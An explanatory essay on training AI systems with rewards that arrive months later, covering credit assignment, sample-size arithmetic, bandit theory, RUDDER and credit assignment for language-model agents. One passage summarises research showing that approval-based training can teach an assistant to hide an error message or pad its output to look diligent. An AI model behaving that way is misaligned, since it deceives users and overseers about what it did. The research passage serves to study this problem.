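# Training AI on rewards that arrive months or years later: credit assignment and the shortage of samples

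## What a delayed reward is and why anyone would wait for one

A delayed reward is one that becomes known only long after the decisions behind it. Many AI systems learn from rewards, which are numbers that score how well the system did. In a board game, the number arrives when the game ends. In medicine, investment or education, the result of a decision may take months or years to show. Developers who train AI systems for such work can reward them immediately for what people think of an answer, or wait and reward them for how the advice turned out. Waiting slows training and leaves few examples to learn from. Universities face much the same choice when they judge teaching, and economists have measured what early judgements of teaching miss.

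### Early and late measures of teaching

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. They compared three measures of a professor: students' ratings, students' grades in the professor's course, and the same students' grades in later courses that build on it.

The academy suits this comparison unusually well. Its registrar assigns students to class sections at random, so strong students cannot seek out particular professors. Students in every section of introductory calculus follow the same syllabus and take the same exam at the same time. The professors split the marking by question, with one marking question 1 for all students and another marking question 2, so a lenient marker cannot raise only their own class's scores. All students, including humanities majors, must then take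 Calculus II and a series of engineering courses.

Carrell and West used these records to estimate each professor's "value added", meaning how much better or worse students scored than comparable students under other professors. A professor one standard deviation above the average raised scores in introductory calculus by only about 0.05 of a standard deviation, or about 0.6 percent of the points in the course. The effect on scores in later courses was about the same size, but different professors tended to produce it. Students whose professors had more than three years' experience did worse on the calculus exam than students of less experienced professors, but better in the follow-on courses.

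On all six student-rating questions that Carrell and West report, professors with higher ratings had higher value added in their own course and lower value added in later ones. On the question about how much students had learned, a rating one point higher was associated with value added 0.59 standard deviations higher in the current course and 0.47 lower in later ones. The professor who ranked last on later grades ranked sixth on ratings and seventh on grades in calculus itself.

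The finding on ratings is moderately firm. All six links with later grades were negative, but three were significant at the 5 percent level and three only at the 10 percent level, and the six questions overlap a good deal. The evidence that early and late grades conflict is weaker. Carrell and West report a correlation of −0.68 between the two rankings of professors, but their underlying estimates of variance and covariance imply a correlation of only about −0.15, and the covariance is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In an earlier version that covered all subjects, Carrell and West found only that ratings were poor predictors of later grades.

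Other studies support the doubt about ratings more than the doubt about exams. Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, studied Bocconi University in Italy, which also assigned students to teachers at random. They found that later performance differed by about 43 percent of a standard deviation between students of the best and worst teachers. The more effective teachers got lower ratings, and ratings also varied with the weather. Insler, McQuoid and colleagues (2021), in *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom*, studied the US Naval Academy, where they could separate scores on a common final exam from the grades instructors chose to give. Instructors who raised exam scores also raised later performance, contrary to the Air Force result. Instructors who graded generously seriously harmed later performance, and popular, easy instructors were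 among the worst. A study of a college mathematics sequence, summarised in Education Next's *First-of-its-kind study measures college instructor quality*, likewise found that effective instructors helped students in both the current course and the next, but could not be identified from their ratings.

So a well-designed early test can predict later learning reasonably well. Ratings alone predicted it poorly in all four places, and the only way to find that out was to wait for the later grades.

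### Episodes, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. At each step the system observes its situation and takes an action, and a reward may follow. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation, and in current systems it is usually a large trained model. An episode is one complete run, from the first decision to the reward for the result. A game of chess is an episode. If a professor's way of teaching is a policy, then one calculus course plus the later grades used to judge it is also an episode. Training changes the policy so that actions that tended to precede high rewards become more likely.

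The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, which adds up all the rewards from the present step onwards and usually gives the later ones less weight:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at that step, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Only the next reward counts if γ is 0, while a distant reward counts as much as the next one if γ is 1. For values in between, a reward's weight shrinks with each step of delay. If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, a reward that arrives a year from now counts less than 3 percent as much as one that arrives tomorrow.

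A step doesn't have to be a fixed length of time, however. If a doctor chooses one treatment and sees the result a year later, the formula can treat the reward as a single step away, because the doctor made only one decision. The discount factor sets how much late rewards count, but it doesn't account for how long people must wait for them, which is the main problem with rewards that take months.

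Many methods also train a value function, which estimates the total future reward to expect from a given situation. In chess, a good value function gives a strong position a high estimate long before the program wins.

### Approval and outcomes

An approval reward, such as student ratings, depends on what a person (or a model of a person) thinks of the work when it is delivered. Grades in later courses are an outcome reward, which depends on what happened in the world after someone used the work.

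Developers often train chatbots on approval using reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People choose which of two answers they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, then train the chatbot to score well on it. This works as intended if the people can see everything that matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows what happens when they see only part of it.

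In one example, an assistant tries to install software on a user's computer and the installation fails. The assistant can leave the error message on the screen or redirect it where the operating system discards it. A user who sees no error cannot tell whether the assistant hid a failure or left the computer untouched. The user prefers either possibility to a visible error, so training on that preference rewards the assistant for hiding the message.

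Let G be the true return of an episode. The evaluator sees only part of the episode, forms a belief about the rest, and judges by the average of G over that belief. Call this average G-obs. Ordinary RLHF recovers G-obs and trains the policy to maximise it, so the policy can succeed by raising the evaluator's estimate, even in ways that leave G unchanged or lower it. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of an episode as the amount by which G-obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not.

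Lang and colleagues then prove a result for cases where the same events always look the same to the evaluator. If a policy is the best possible by G-obs but not by G, it must differ from the policy that is best by G in at least one of two ways. It may make evaluators overestimate it more (deceptive inflation), or it may sacrifice real return so that evaluators underestimate it less (overjustification). An assistant overjustifies, for example, when it fills the screen with needless logs to show how hard it is working. The proof assumes that evaluators choose by a simple statistical rule, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic. It does not require the system to intend any deception, and later experiments with language models support the concern.

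An obvious check is to base the reward on the outcome. If the developer waits a week and tests whether the software runs, hiding the error message earns nothing. Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton have argued more broadly for rewards based on the consequences of actions.

A grade in a later course is still a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, since the Air Force presumably wants officers who understand the engineering. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it their target. Late outcomes are appealing partly because they are difficult to target directly. Professors at the academy receive the calculus exam before their students take it, so they can coach for it, but it is much harder for them to coach for an aeronautics exam that colleagues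 in another department will write long afterwards.

### Credit assignment and the four difficulties in "delay"

The same delay makes an outcome hard to learn from. Academy students take about 30 core courses, and by the time they reach aeronautics, many teachers have affected how well they do. Credit assignment means working out which earlier decisions caused a later result, and how much each contributed.

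Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, pointed out in 1961 that a program makes a vast number of internal decisions in winning a game of chess, and that the win alone does not show which of them deserve credit. He described an early machine that generated short computer programs at random and, after each success, made every instruction in the successful program a little more likely to appear again. It learned to solve some very simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky attributed this failure to rewarding instructions individually when they work in groups.

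*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the credit assignment problem as learning how an action influences an outcome from a finite amount of experience. In its toy example, a system chooses between two actions at every step, but only the first choice determines whether it gets the reward. After one success, all the choices look equally good. The system has to compare many episodes, with different choices at different steps, to learn that the later choices made no difference.

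The difficulty of that comparison depends on what is wrong with the feedback. People tend to use "delay" for four problems that can occur separately and have different remedies.

The most obvious problem with a delayed reward is the waiting time. A gardener who grows walnut trees from seed may wait ten years for the first nuts. Planting a thousand trees gives a thousand results, but the gardener still has to wait ten years before using them to choose better seed. A serial round in reinforcement learning is one cycle of acting, waiting for outcomes and updating the policy. Episodes can run in parallel within a round, but each round can start only after the previous one ends, so a one-year delay allows at most ten rounds in a decade.

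Having few episodes is a separate problem from delay, and it can happen even when there is no wait. A couple planning their own wedding will know by the end of the evening whether the seating plan worked, but they are unlikely to get many chances to use what they learned.

Noise is the part of an outcome that comes from chance or from causes unrelated to the decision. A poker player sees the result of each hand within minutes and can play thousands of hands, yet luck decides so many of them that a bad player may win for weeks. Averaging over more episodes reduces the error slowly, because halving it takes four times as many. In the case of the calculus professors, a researcher who knew nothing else about the students would need roughly 6,300 under each of two professors to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 of a standard deviation at the usual 5 percent significance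 level. The average professor in Carrell and West's data taught about 135. With so few students per professor, a study can establish that professors differ while its estimate for any one of them remains quite uncertain.

Collecting more data does not remove confounding, in which a third factor influences both the decision and the outcome. Children with private tutors may well have lower marks than their classmates, because parents hire tutors when marks are already falling. Someone who looked only at tutoring and marks could conclude that tutors do harm, and a larger survey would make them more confident of it. At an ordinary university, good students may choose good professors, and their later grades then reflect both. The academy's registrar prevents this by assigning students at random. The past decisions that an AI system learns from were usually not made at random, so its developers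 have to adjust for differences between the cases, and they can adjust only for those that the records include.

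## How many training episodes a long delay leaves

If a developer assigns advice at random, as the Air Force Academy's registrar assigned students, confounding is not much of a concern. The long wait, small samples and noise still limit how much can be learned, and we can estimate that limit with simple arithmetic.

Suppose a company runs an AI adviser for small businesses. It takes on 10,000 new clients a year, advises each one on matters such as prices, loans and hiring, and records the client's profit over the following twelve months. Each client's year is one episode, and the profit is the outcome reward.

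### Parallel episodes and serial rounds

With a one-year delay, the company can complete at most three serial rounds in a three-year project, updating the policy once at the end of each. The third update comes on the last day, so the project ends before anyone can find out how the final policy performs. With a one-hour delay, the same project could fit 26,280 rounds.

In practice, clients would sign up throughout the year, at about 27 a day, and from the second year results would come in at the same rate. The company could then update the policy daily. But each update would reflect advice given a year earlier, and the company would have to wait another year to learn whether the update had helped. Three successive improvements, each based on the results of the last, would still take three years.

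Ten times as many clients would give the company 300,000 episodes instead of 30,000, but still in only three rounds. The limit of three rounds matters little if the company has already listed the alternatives, because one large round can compare them all, but it matters much more if each new idea depends on how the last one worked. Reinforcement learning on language models usually works this way, with hundreds or thousands of updates, each using fresh attempts from the latest version of the model.

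Clients in the same round also share the same economy, so their results are correlated, which limits how much adding more clients can help. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) describes a similar limit for repeated attempts at one task. If the results have a correlation of ρ with each other, any number of attempts gives no more information than 1/ρ independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, an average over 10,000 clients would be about as precise as an average over 99 unrelated ones. Random assignment removes most of this problem when the company compares two kinds of advice within a year, because a recession lowers profits in both groups, but it doesn't help if the recession changes which advice is better. If thousands of businesses do well after borrowing to expand during a boom, their results are still evidence from only one boom.

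### How many clients a comparison needs

Say the company has two versions of the adviser and wants to know which leads to higher profits. It gives each version to a random half of the clients, and statisticians call each half an arm of the experiment. Profits differ between clients for many reasons besides the advice. Let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of profit and δ (delta) the true difference between the two versions' average results. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives the standard formula for the number of clients in each arm:

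n = 2σ²(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / δ²

Here α is the significance level, the chance that the experiment finds a difference when the versions are equally good. The power, 1 − β, is the chance that it finds a difference when there really is one of size δ. The z terms convert these chances into standard deviations of the normal curve. Researchers usually choose a significance level of 5 percent and a power of 80 percent, which makes the z terms 1.96 and 0.84. Their sum squared is about 7.85, and twice that is close to 16. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, therefore suggested that researchers memorise a shorter version:

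n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

If profits have a standard deviation of £50,000, a version that adds £10,000 to the average client's profit has an effect of 0.2σ. The company needs 800 clients to detect it, 400 per arm. To detect an effect of £2,500, or 0.05σ, it needs 12,800 clients, which is 16 times as many and more than it gets in a year.

| True effect | In pounds | Clients needed | Time to sign them up | Time until the last outcome |
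|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2σ | 10,000 | 800 | 1 month | 13 months |
| 0.05σ | 2,500 | 12,800 | 15 months | 27 months |
| 0.02σ | 1,000 | 80,000 | 8 years | 9 years |

The company can reduce these numbers by accounting for what it already knows about each client. If the previous year's profit and the type of business together explain three quarters of the variance in profit, only a quarter remains as noise, and the company needs 3,200 clients instead of 12,800. This works best for established businesses with steady profits and does little for start-ups, which have no previous year's profit to use.

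### A hundred decisions in each episode

Comparing two whole versions doesn't show which pieces of advice made the difference. Suppose the adviser makes 100 decisions for each client, each between two options, and the better option always adds 0.02σ, or £1,000. The company settles each decision for each client by a separate coin toss. Half of all clients get each option at the first decision, and the other 99 decisions balance out between the two halves. The same is true of every other decision, so each client takes part in 100 experiments at once.

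Each experiment needs 80,000 clients, or eight years' supply, but all 100 experiments use the same clients. If the company tested one decision at a time, with new clients for each, it would need 800 years.

It takes eight years to have an 80 percent chance of establishing any given effect, but the policy can improve well before then, because raising average profit doesn't require establishing each effect. After one year, 5,000 clients have had each option at each decision. The standard error of the difference between the options is then 0.02σ, the same size as the true effect. If the company adopts whichever option looks better, it will choose correctly about 84 percent of the time. Compared with choosing at random, getting all 100 decisions right would raise the average profit by 1σ, and getting 84 right would raise it by 0.68σ.

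Dividing the same total benefit among more decisions makes learning much slower. With 1,000 decisions worth 0.002σ each, the company would pick the better option only 54 percent of the time after a year of data, for a gain of 0.08σ. It would need a million clients, or a century of data, to reach 84 percent. The time needed to improve a policy from outcomes therefore depends heavily on how much the policy has left to learn. A model with a good deal of business knowledge may need outcome data for only a few close decisions.

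The calculation also assumes that the effects of the decisions add up. But hiring a salesperson may pay only if the business also raises its prices, much as the instructions worked in groups in the program-writing machine Minsky described. Among 100 decisions, there are 4,950 pairs that could interact. Detecting that one choice changes the value of another by 0.02σ takes 320,000 clients, four times as many as detecting an ordinary effect of that size. If the company wants firm conclusions about all 100 decisions, it also needs a stricter significance level, because at 5 percent about five useless options would pass the test by luck. Dividing the level by 100, a common correction, raises the requirement from 80,000 clients to about 187,000.

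### Delay in bandit problems

Theorists have studied how much delayed rewards hurt learning in bandit problems. In these problems, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward only for the option it picked. Its regret is the total reward it would have earned by always choosing the best option, minus what it actually earned.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, analysed how late rewards affect regret. They measured delay by the number of decisions still waiting for a result, which for the adviser is about 10,000. In the stochastic case, where each option's rewards follow a fixed distribution, delay adds a limited amount to the regret. With two versions that differ by 0.05σ, the extra regret is at most what the company would lose by giving the worse version to one full year of clients. This loss occurs only once, so over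 ten years it becomes a small part of the total.

The method behind this result stores incoming rewards in a separate queue for each option. When an ordinary learning algorithm, designed for immediate rewards, selects an option, it takes a reward from that option's queue. If the queue is empty, real clients keep getting that option until a reward arrives for it. The algorithm has no information about how old the rewards are, but their age makes no difference if the world doesn't change.

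In the adversarial case, rewards may change in any way over time, and the delay multiplies the regret. Joulani and colleagues run many copies of the learning algorithm, each of which makes one decision and then waits for the result before making another. The adviser would need about 10,000 copies, and each would learn from one client a year. Regret without delay typically grows with the square root of the number of decisions, and in that case a delay of 10,000 decisions multiplies the bound by about 100. For rewards between 0 and 1, the worst possible regret over three years is 30,000, while the bound is roughly 17,000 even before any constant factors, so it guarantees almost nothing. Joulani and colleagues did not prove that every bandit algorithm must do this badly, and the markets the adviser's clients operate in are neither fixed nor completely arbitrary.

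The results on rounds are more encouraging. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) starts from clinical trials, where doctors treat one group of patients and use the results to plan the next group. The paper's method gives two treatments equally often in each batch and commits to one as soon as a statistical test indicates that it is better. If no test has done so by the last batch, every remaining patient gets the treatment with the better average result so far.

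For T patients in M batches, the regret of this method grows roughly as T to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)). A single batch leaves no chance to learn, so the regret can grow in proportion to T. Ignoring constants, two batches reduce it to T^(2/3), which is about 965 for 30,000 patients, and three reduce it to T^(4/7), or about 362. A learner that updates after every patient gets T^(1/2), or about 173. Perchet and colleagues also proved that no other method can do much better with the same number of batches. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends the result to more than two options. It also covers a stronger guarantee, under which regret falls when one option is clearly better. This guarantee takes a number of batches proportional to log T. Ignoring constants again, that is about ten batches for 30,000 patients, or a decade at one batch a year.

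These results apply only loosely to the adviser. Perchet and colleagues let the experimenter choose the size of each batch, and the first batch should be a small fraction of the total. The adviser has to serve 10,000 clients, a third of the three-year total, before the first results come in. More importantly, the options in a bandit problem are available from the start. Three rounds can be enough to choose the best of a few known strategies, but they may not be enough to develop a good strategy by repeated revision.

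### One reward for many steps

The adviser's 100 decisions also form a sequence, in which early advice changes the situation that later advice must address. The number of steps in an episode is its horizon, H. With two options at each of 100 steps, there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences, and the company will see only a tiny fraction of them. Researchers had therefore suspected that the number of episodes needed to learn from final results alone might grow exponentially with the horizon.

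*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares data from process supervision, where the learner sees a reward for every step, with data from outcome supervision, where it sees only the total. The paper's method estimates step rewards whose sums match the observed totals as closely as possible. It then gives these estimates to an ordinary learning algorithm as if they were observed rewards.

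The obvious danger is that errors cancel. The estimates might overrate the early steps and underrate the late ones by the same amount, and the totals would still match. Jia and colleagues prove that this can't happen consistently in situations that the data cover well. Many different beginnings lead to the same situation, and each can continue in many different ways. For the totals to match across all these combinations, the errors in the beginnings and in the endings must each be nearly constant. The resulting bound is

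error ≲ H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/p) / N)

The error is the difference between a policy's true average reward and the average predicted from the estimated step rewards. N is the number of episodes, |R| is the number of candidate reward models, and p is the chance that the guarantee fails. The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". C measures how much the new policy differs from the old one, which produced the data. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often the old one did. For a given accuracy, the number of episodes needed grows as H³, where H is the horizon. For long horizons, this polynomial is far smaller than an exponential such as 2^H. In this sense, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the horizon.

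The theorem assumes that the episodes are independent and all come from one fixed policy. The description of each situation must include everything that affects what happens next. The total reward must be the sum of the step rewards, and the correct reward model must be among the candidates. C also has to be moderate, so the old policy must have taken the actions the new one would take reasonably often.

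The condition on C is hard for language models to meet. Their situation at each step is usually the whole text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. As Jia and colleagues acknowledge, covering every situation then amounts to covering every sequence. Emadi studies processes in which C grows exponentially with the horizon, and finds that the signal an early step leaves in the final result fades exponentially too. In one of Emadi's examples, a chip factory has 50 stages and tests 10,000 finished wafers. If each stage passes on 85 percent of the signal from the one before, engineers can trace a fault back through only about 47 stages, so they need at least one inspection along the way. At 90 percent, they could trace it through 72 stages, more than the factory has.

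Even where the theorem holds, a polynomial factor can make training impractical if episodes are scarce. Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies H³ by 1,000. A developer who trains a model on mathematics problems can generate more attempts with more computers, so a large factor mostly means that training costs more. The adviser gets 10,000 episodes a year however much the company spends on computers, so if it needs 100 times as many episodes, collecting them takes 100 years instead of one.

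H³ is an upper limit. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) worked out how many of the extra episodes are unavoidable. On their scale, where the total reward runs from 0 to H, learning from totals takes about H⁴/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best policy. The corresponding lower limit with step rewards is H³/ε². They conclude that learning from totals takes H times as many episodes in the worst case. The powers look higher than in the earlier theorem only because Jia and colleagues scale the total to lie between 0 and 1. On that scale, the new requirement is H²/ε².

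In the adviser example, the extra factor arises because the company sees only the total profit, which includes the noise from every decision. Suppose that noise consists of 100 equal and independent parts, one for each decision. If the company could observe each decision's contribution separately, each would have a hundredth of the total's variance, and 800 clients would be enough to detect an effect of 0.02σ. With only the total profit, the company needs 80,000. RUDDER and other methods that move a late reward to earlier steps are meant to avoid some of this increase.

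Learning can take far more episodes when success requires every step to go right. Suppose a lock has 20 switches and opens only if all 20 are in the correct position. Someone who flips them at random and sees only whether the lock opens learns almost nothing from a failure, since one wrong switch looks the same as 20. Ren and Xie prove that the number of episodes needed for tasks of this kind can grow as 2^H, where H is the number of steps. By their bound, coming within 12.5 percentage points of the best possible success rate can take at least 262,144 episodes for 20 steps, or 26 years of the adviser's clients. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) covers learners that gather their own data as they go. It gives a polynomial guarantee under assumptions similar to those of Jia and colleagues. It also presents a two-step problem in which the number of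 episodes needed to learn from totals grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. Known algorithms solve that problem efficiently when there is a reward at each step.

The guarantee depends on how the steps combine. Many small savings in a client's costs roughly add up. A new product that needs a permit, a supplier and a distributor depends more on every step succeeding, so the company would benefit from recording each stage of such projects separately.

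### Information per hour of training

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used information theory to study the same scarcity in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Language models first learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text. Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of this training. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model must write a whole attempt before it learns anything, and the result provides at most one bit. It provides a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time, because a more predictable result carries less information.

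For reasoning problems that take more than 10,000 tokens, this comes to less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a skilled person an hour or two, Ord guesses that an attempt uses about a million tokens. He concludes that reinforcement learning supplies 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than next-token prediction, and that the gap widens as tasks get longer. He also cites the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who says that learning one bit per month from month-long projects is a slow way to make progress.

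If the company records only whether each client made a profit, it receives at most one bit of information per client, or 10,000 bits a year. At 3 bits per token, a model could get as much from about 3,300 tokens of ordinary text, or a few pages. The exact profit contains more than one bit, though much of the extra detail is noise. Ord doubts that models can extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

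These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord notes that they may exaggerate the practical difference. A bit about whether a plan worked can be far more useful than a bit about the wording of a careless online comment. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in mathematics and programming. Ord's explanation is that it teaches narrow skills deeply, while next-token prediction teaches a little about almost everything.

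In a later essay, *How well does RL scale*, Ord estimated that developers would need about a million times as much computing power for reinforcement learning to match the improvement from one generation of GPT models to the next. In reply to his wider argument, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argued that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. This is a fair objection to a forecast about computing costs, but it matters less for the adviser, because cheaper computing doesn't shorten the year-long wait for a client's outcome. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has also said that training data for long tasks are scarce.

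### Outcomes from a model that no longer exists

By the time a client's results arrive, the company has probably replaced the model that gave the advice. If it releases a new model every six months, the first profits come in just as the third model goes into service. The new model can still learn from the records of what happened to businesses that followed the advice, but those records cover only what the old model recommended.

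The factor C in the theorem of Jia and colleagues measures this mismatch. Suppose the old model advised one client in 100 to lease equipment instead of buying it, and the new model would give that advice to half of similar clients. C is then at least 50, and the number of episodes that the theorem requires grows in proportion. Only 100 of last year's 10,000 clients leased anything, so the records contain little evidence about leasing, and they contain none about advice that the old model never gave. The company could keep using the old model until its results arrived, but clients would then get a year of advice that the company believes it can improve on.

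The world also changes while a reward is delayed. A US business that took out a variable-rate loan in January 2021 paid low interest all year, because the Federal Reserve kept its main rate near zero. An adviser that learned from those results in January 2022 would have recommended more such loans, just before the Federal Reserve began its fastest series of rate rises in decades. The result that delay only adds to the regret in bandit problems doesn't apply here, because it assumes that old rewards are as informative as new ones.

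Changing conditions also limit how much the company can gain by waiting for more data. If outcomes are a fair guide to current conditions for only two years after they arrive, the company never has more than about 20,000 usable episodes, enough to reliably detect effects of 0.04σ or more. Detecting the 0.02σ effect of the £1,000 decisions would take eight years of clients, and most of those records would be out of date before the last ones came in.

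## RUDDER and learned value functions: moving a late reward to earlier steps

A company that can never have more than about 20,000 usable episodes needs to learn as much as possible from each one. A value function can help by letting a program use what it knows about later steps to judge earlier ones. But the program first has to learn the value function from the same late rewards, and there are two classic ways to do that.

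### Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning

Let V(Sₜ) be the program's current estimate of the return from the situation at step t. A Monte Carlo method waits until the episode ends and then moves each estimate towards the return that actually followed:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Gₜ − V(Sₜ)]

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves. Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait for the end. It moves each estimate towards the next reward plus the estimate for the next situation:

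V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

The expression in square brackets is the TD error, which measures how much better or worse the prospects look one step later.

Suppose a project has five steps and always ends with a reward of 100. There is no discounting, the learning rate is 0.5, and all estimates start at 0. The program updates each estimate once per episode, from the first step to the last.

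| Episodes | Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monte Carlo | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | TD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | Monte Carlo | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | TD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| 5 | Monte Carlo | 96.9 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| 5 | TD | 3.1 | 18.8 | 50 | 81.3 | 96.9 |

With TD learning, the reward's effect on the estimates moves back one step per episode. The estimate for step 1 passes 90 after 14 episodes, compared with four for Monte Carlo. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues proved in *RUDDER* (2019) that the number of TD updates needed to correct a wrong estimate can grow exponentially with the number of steps, for example if the program gives every past update equal weight instead of using a fixed learning rate. But a developer who has stored the episodes can run them through the formula repeatedly,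 so the main drawback of slow TD learning is the extra computing time.

TD learning does better than Monte Carlo averaging when luck affects the result. Suppose half of all projects that reach step 3 end with 100 and half with 0, and the program has seen 1,000 such projects. It then tries a new first step twice, and both projects reach step 3 and happen to end with 100. A Monte Carlo average puts the value of the new first step at 100, while TD learning puts it near 50 because it uses the results of all the projects that reached step 3.

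The lower figure is right only if step 3 is the same situation in both cases. If the new first step also won the client a better supplier, and the description of step 3 doesn't mention suppliers, TD learning will miss the benefit however many episodes it is trained on. Monte Carlo estimates would eventually reflect it. TD learning avoids the high variance of Monte Carlo estimates, but it can introduce bias, which Monte Carlo estimates don't have.

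Many systems combine the two. They estimate an action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the average action in that situation, by adding up the TD errors that follow it:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here δₜ is the TD error at step t, and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, only the first error counts. If λ is 1, the sum equals the Monte Carlo return minus V(Sₜ). If λ is 0.9 and there is no discounting, the error from an unexpected reward 100 steps later has a weight of less than 0.003 percent, so early actions get almost no credit for that reward until the value function learns to predict it.

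### How RUDDER redistributes a reward

RUDDER treats credit assignment as a prediction problem. Arjona-Medina and colleagues train a network on finished episodes to predict the final return at each step from everything that has happened so far. The change in the prediction at each step becomes the reward for that step. A correction at the end of the episode makes up any difference between the predicted and true return.

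Suppose the predictions after each step of a five-step project are 40, 70, 65, 65 and 90, and the project then earns 100. The steps get rewards of 40, 30, −5, 0 and 25, and the correction is 10. These add up to the original reward of 100. Because the total for every episode stays the same, the best policy does too, even if the predictions are poor. If the predictions are accurate, each reward already includes that step's expected later consequences, so the program can judge an action by averaging the rewards that come immediately after it.

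The last situation in an episode often contains a summary of everything before it, such as a running score. A network could predict the return from that summary alone, and the early actions that earned the score would get no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore gave the network the differences between successive situations. An ordinary network also makes a fresh prediction at each step, and its random errors look like real changes. They instead used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward from step to step, so its prediction tends to stay the same unless something relevant happens.

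Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three small artificial tasks, counting the episodes each method took to reach 90 percent of the best possible return. In one task, a program on a grid can walk towards a bomb and try to defuse it, which half the time earns a reward of 1,000 at the end, or collect small immediate rewards for running away. In another, it chooses a branch of a tree and then moves at random, so later luck obscures the value of the choice. In the third, only the first two of 20 moves matter, and the right ones bring a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end. RUDDER learned faster than Monte Carlo, TD methods and reward shaping in every comparison, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. However, the tasks were designed to expose the other methods' weaknesses.

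The results on 52 Atari video games were more mixed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without RUDDER. The version with RUDDER learned faster in 32 games and had higher final scores in 29. It did much better than PPO alone in four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards. For example, it scored 192 against 56 in Bowling and 1,827 against 616 in Solaris.

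The delays in those four games were between 122 and 272 frames, about two to five seconds of play. Each training run used 200 million frames, more than a month of play. RUDDER makes a long sequence of steps easier to learn from, but the network still needs finished episodes, which take a year each for the small-business adviser.

### Credit assignment for language-model agents

*SpikeCredit* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same idea to simulated robots learning to walk and swim with a single reward at the end of each episode. It divides that reward among the steps according to signals inside the robot's control network. On a simulated swimmer, it earned more than twice the return of a baseline that received a reward at every step.

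RUDDER and many of its successors assume that the late reward is a sum of contributions from individual steps. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards* that people often judge an experience by its most striking moments. Their model learns a reward and a weight for each step, so a few steps can dominate the total. It outperformed earlier methods on simulated movement tasks with delays of 5 to 500 steps.

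Language models have created far more demand for such methods. Zhang's *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reviews 69 papers on credit assignment for language models that appeared between January 2024 and July 2026. Many start from a method called GRPO, which has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two out of eight attempts succeed, every token in those two gets a score of +0.75, and every token in the other six gets −0.25. GRPO is a Monte Carlo method that doesn't distinguish between the steps of an attempt.

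That works fairly well for a mathematics problem. But a model working as an agent, for example by fixing a bug in a large program, may take dozens of turns, running commands and reading the results. In one set-up that Zhang describes, agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the agent makes a fatal mistake on turn 3, GRPO penalises the sensible turns that follow as much as the mistake itself.

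VinePPO estimates the value of an intermediate point in a solution by generating several new endings from it and averaging their rewards. Restarting from such a point is easy when the situation consists only of text, but harder when an agent has changed files or sent messages. AgentPRM therefore uses TD learning to value each turn, and the paper reports that this needs about an eighth as many samples as Monte Carlo labelling. GiGPO finds moments when different attempts reached the same situation and compares what the agent did next.

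Other methods are closer to RUDDER. SPA-RL trains a small network to estimate progress towards completing the task, and rewards each turn for increasing that estimate. IGPO rewards a turn for raising the estimated probability of success. Another group uses a language model to predict how a finished attempt would have gone if one turn had been different.

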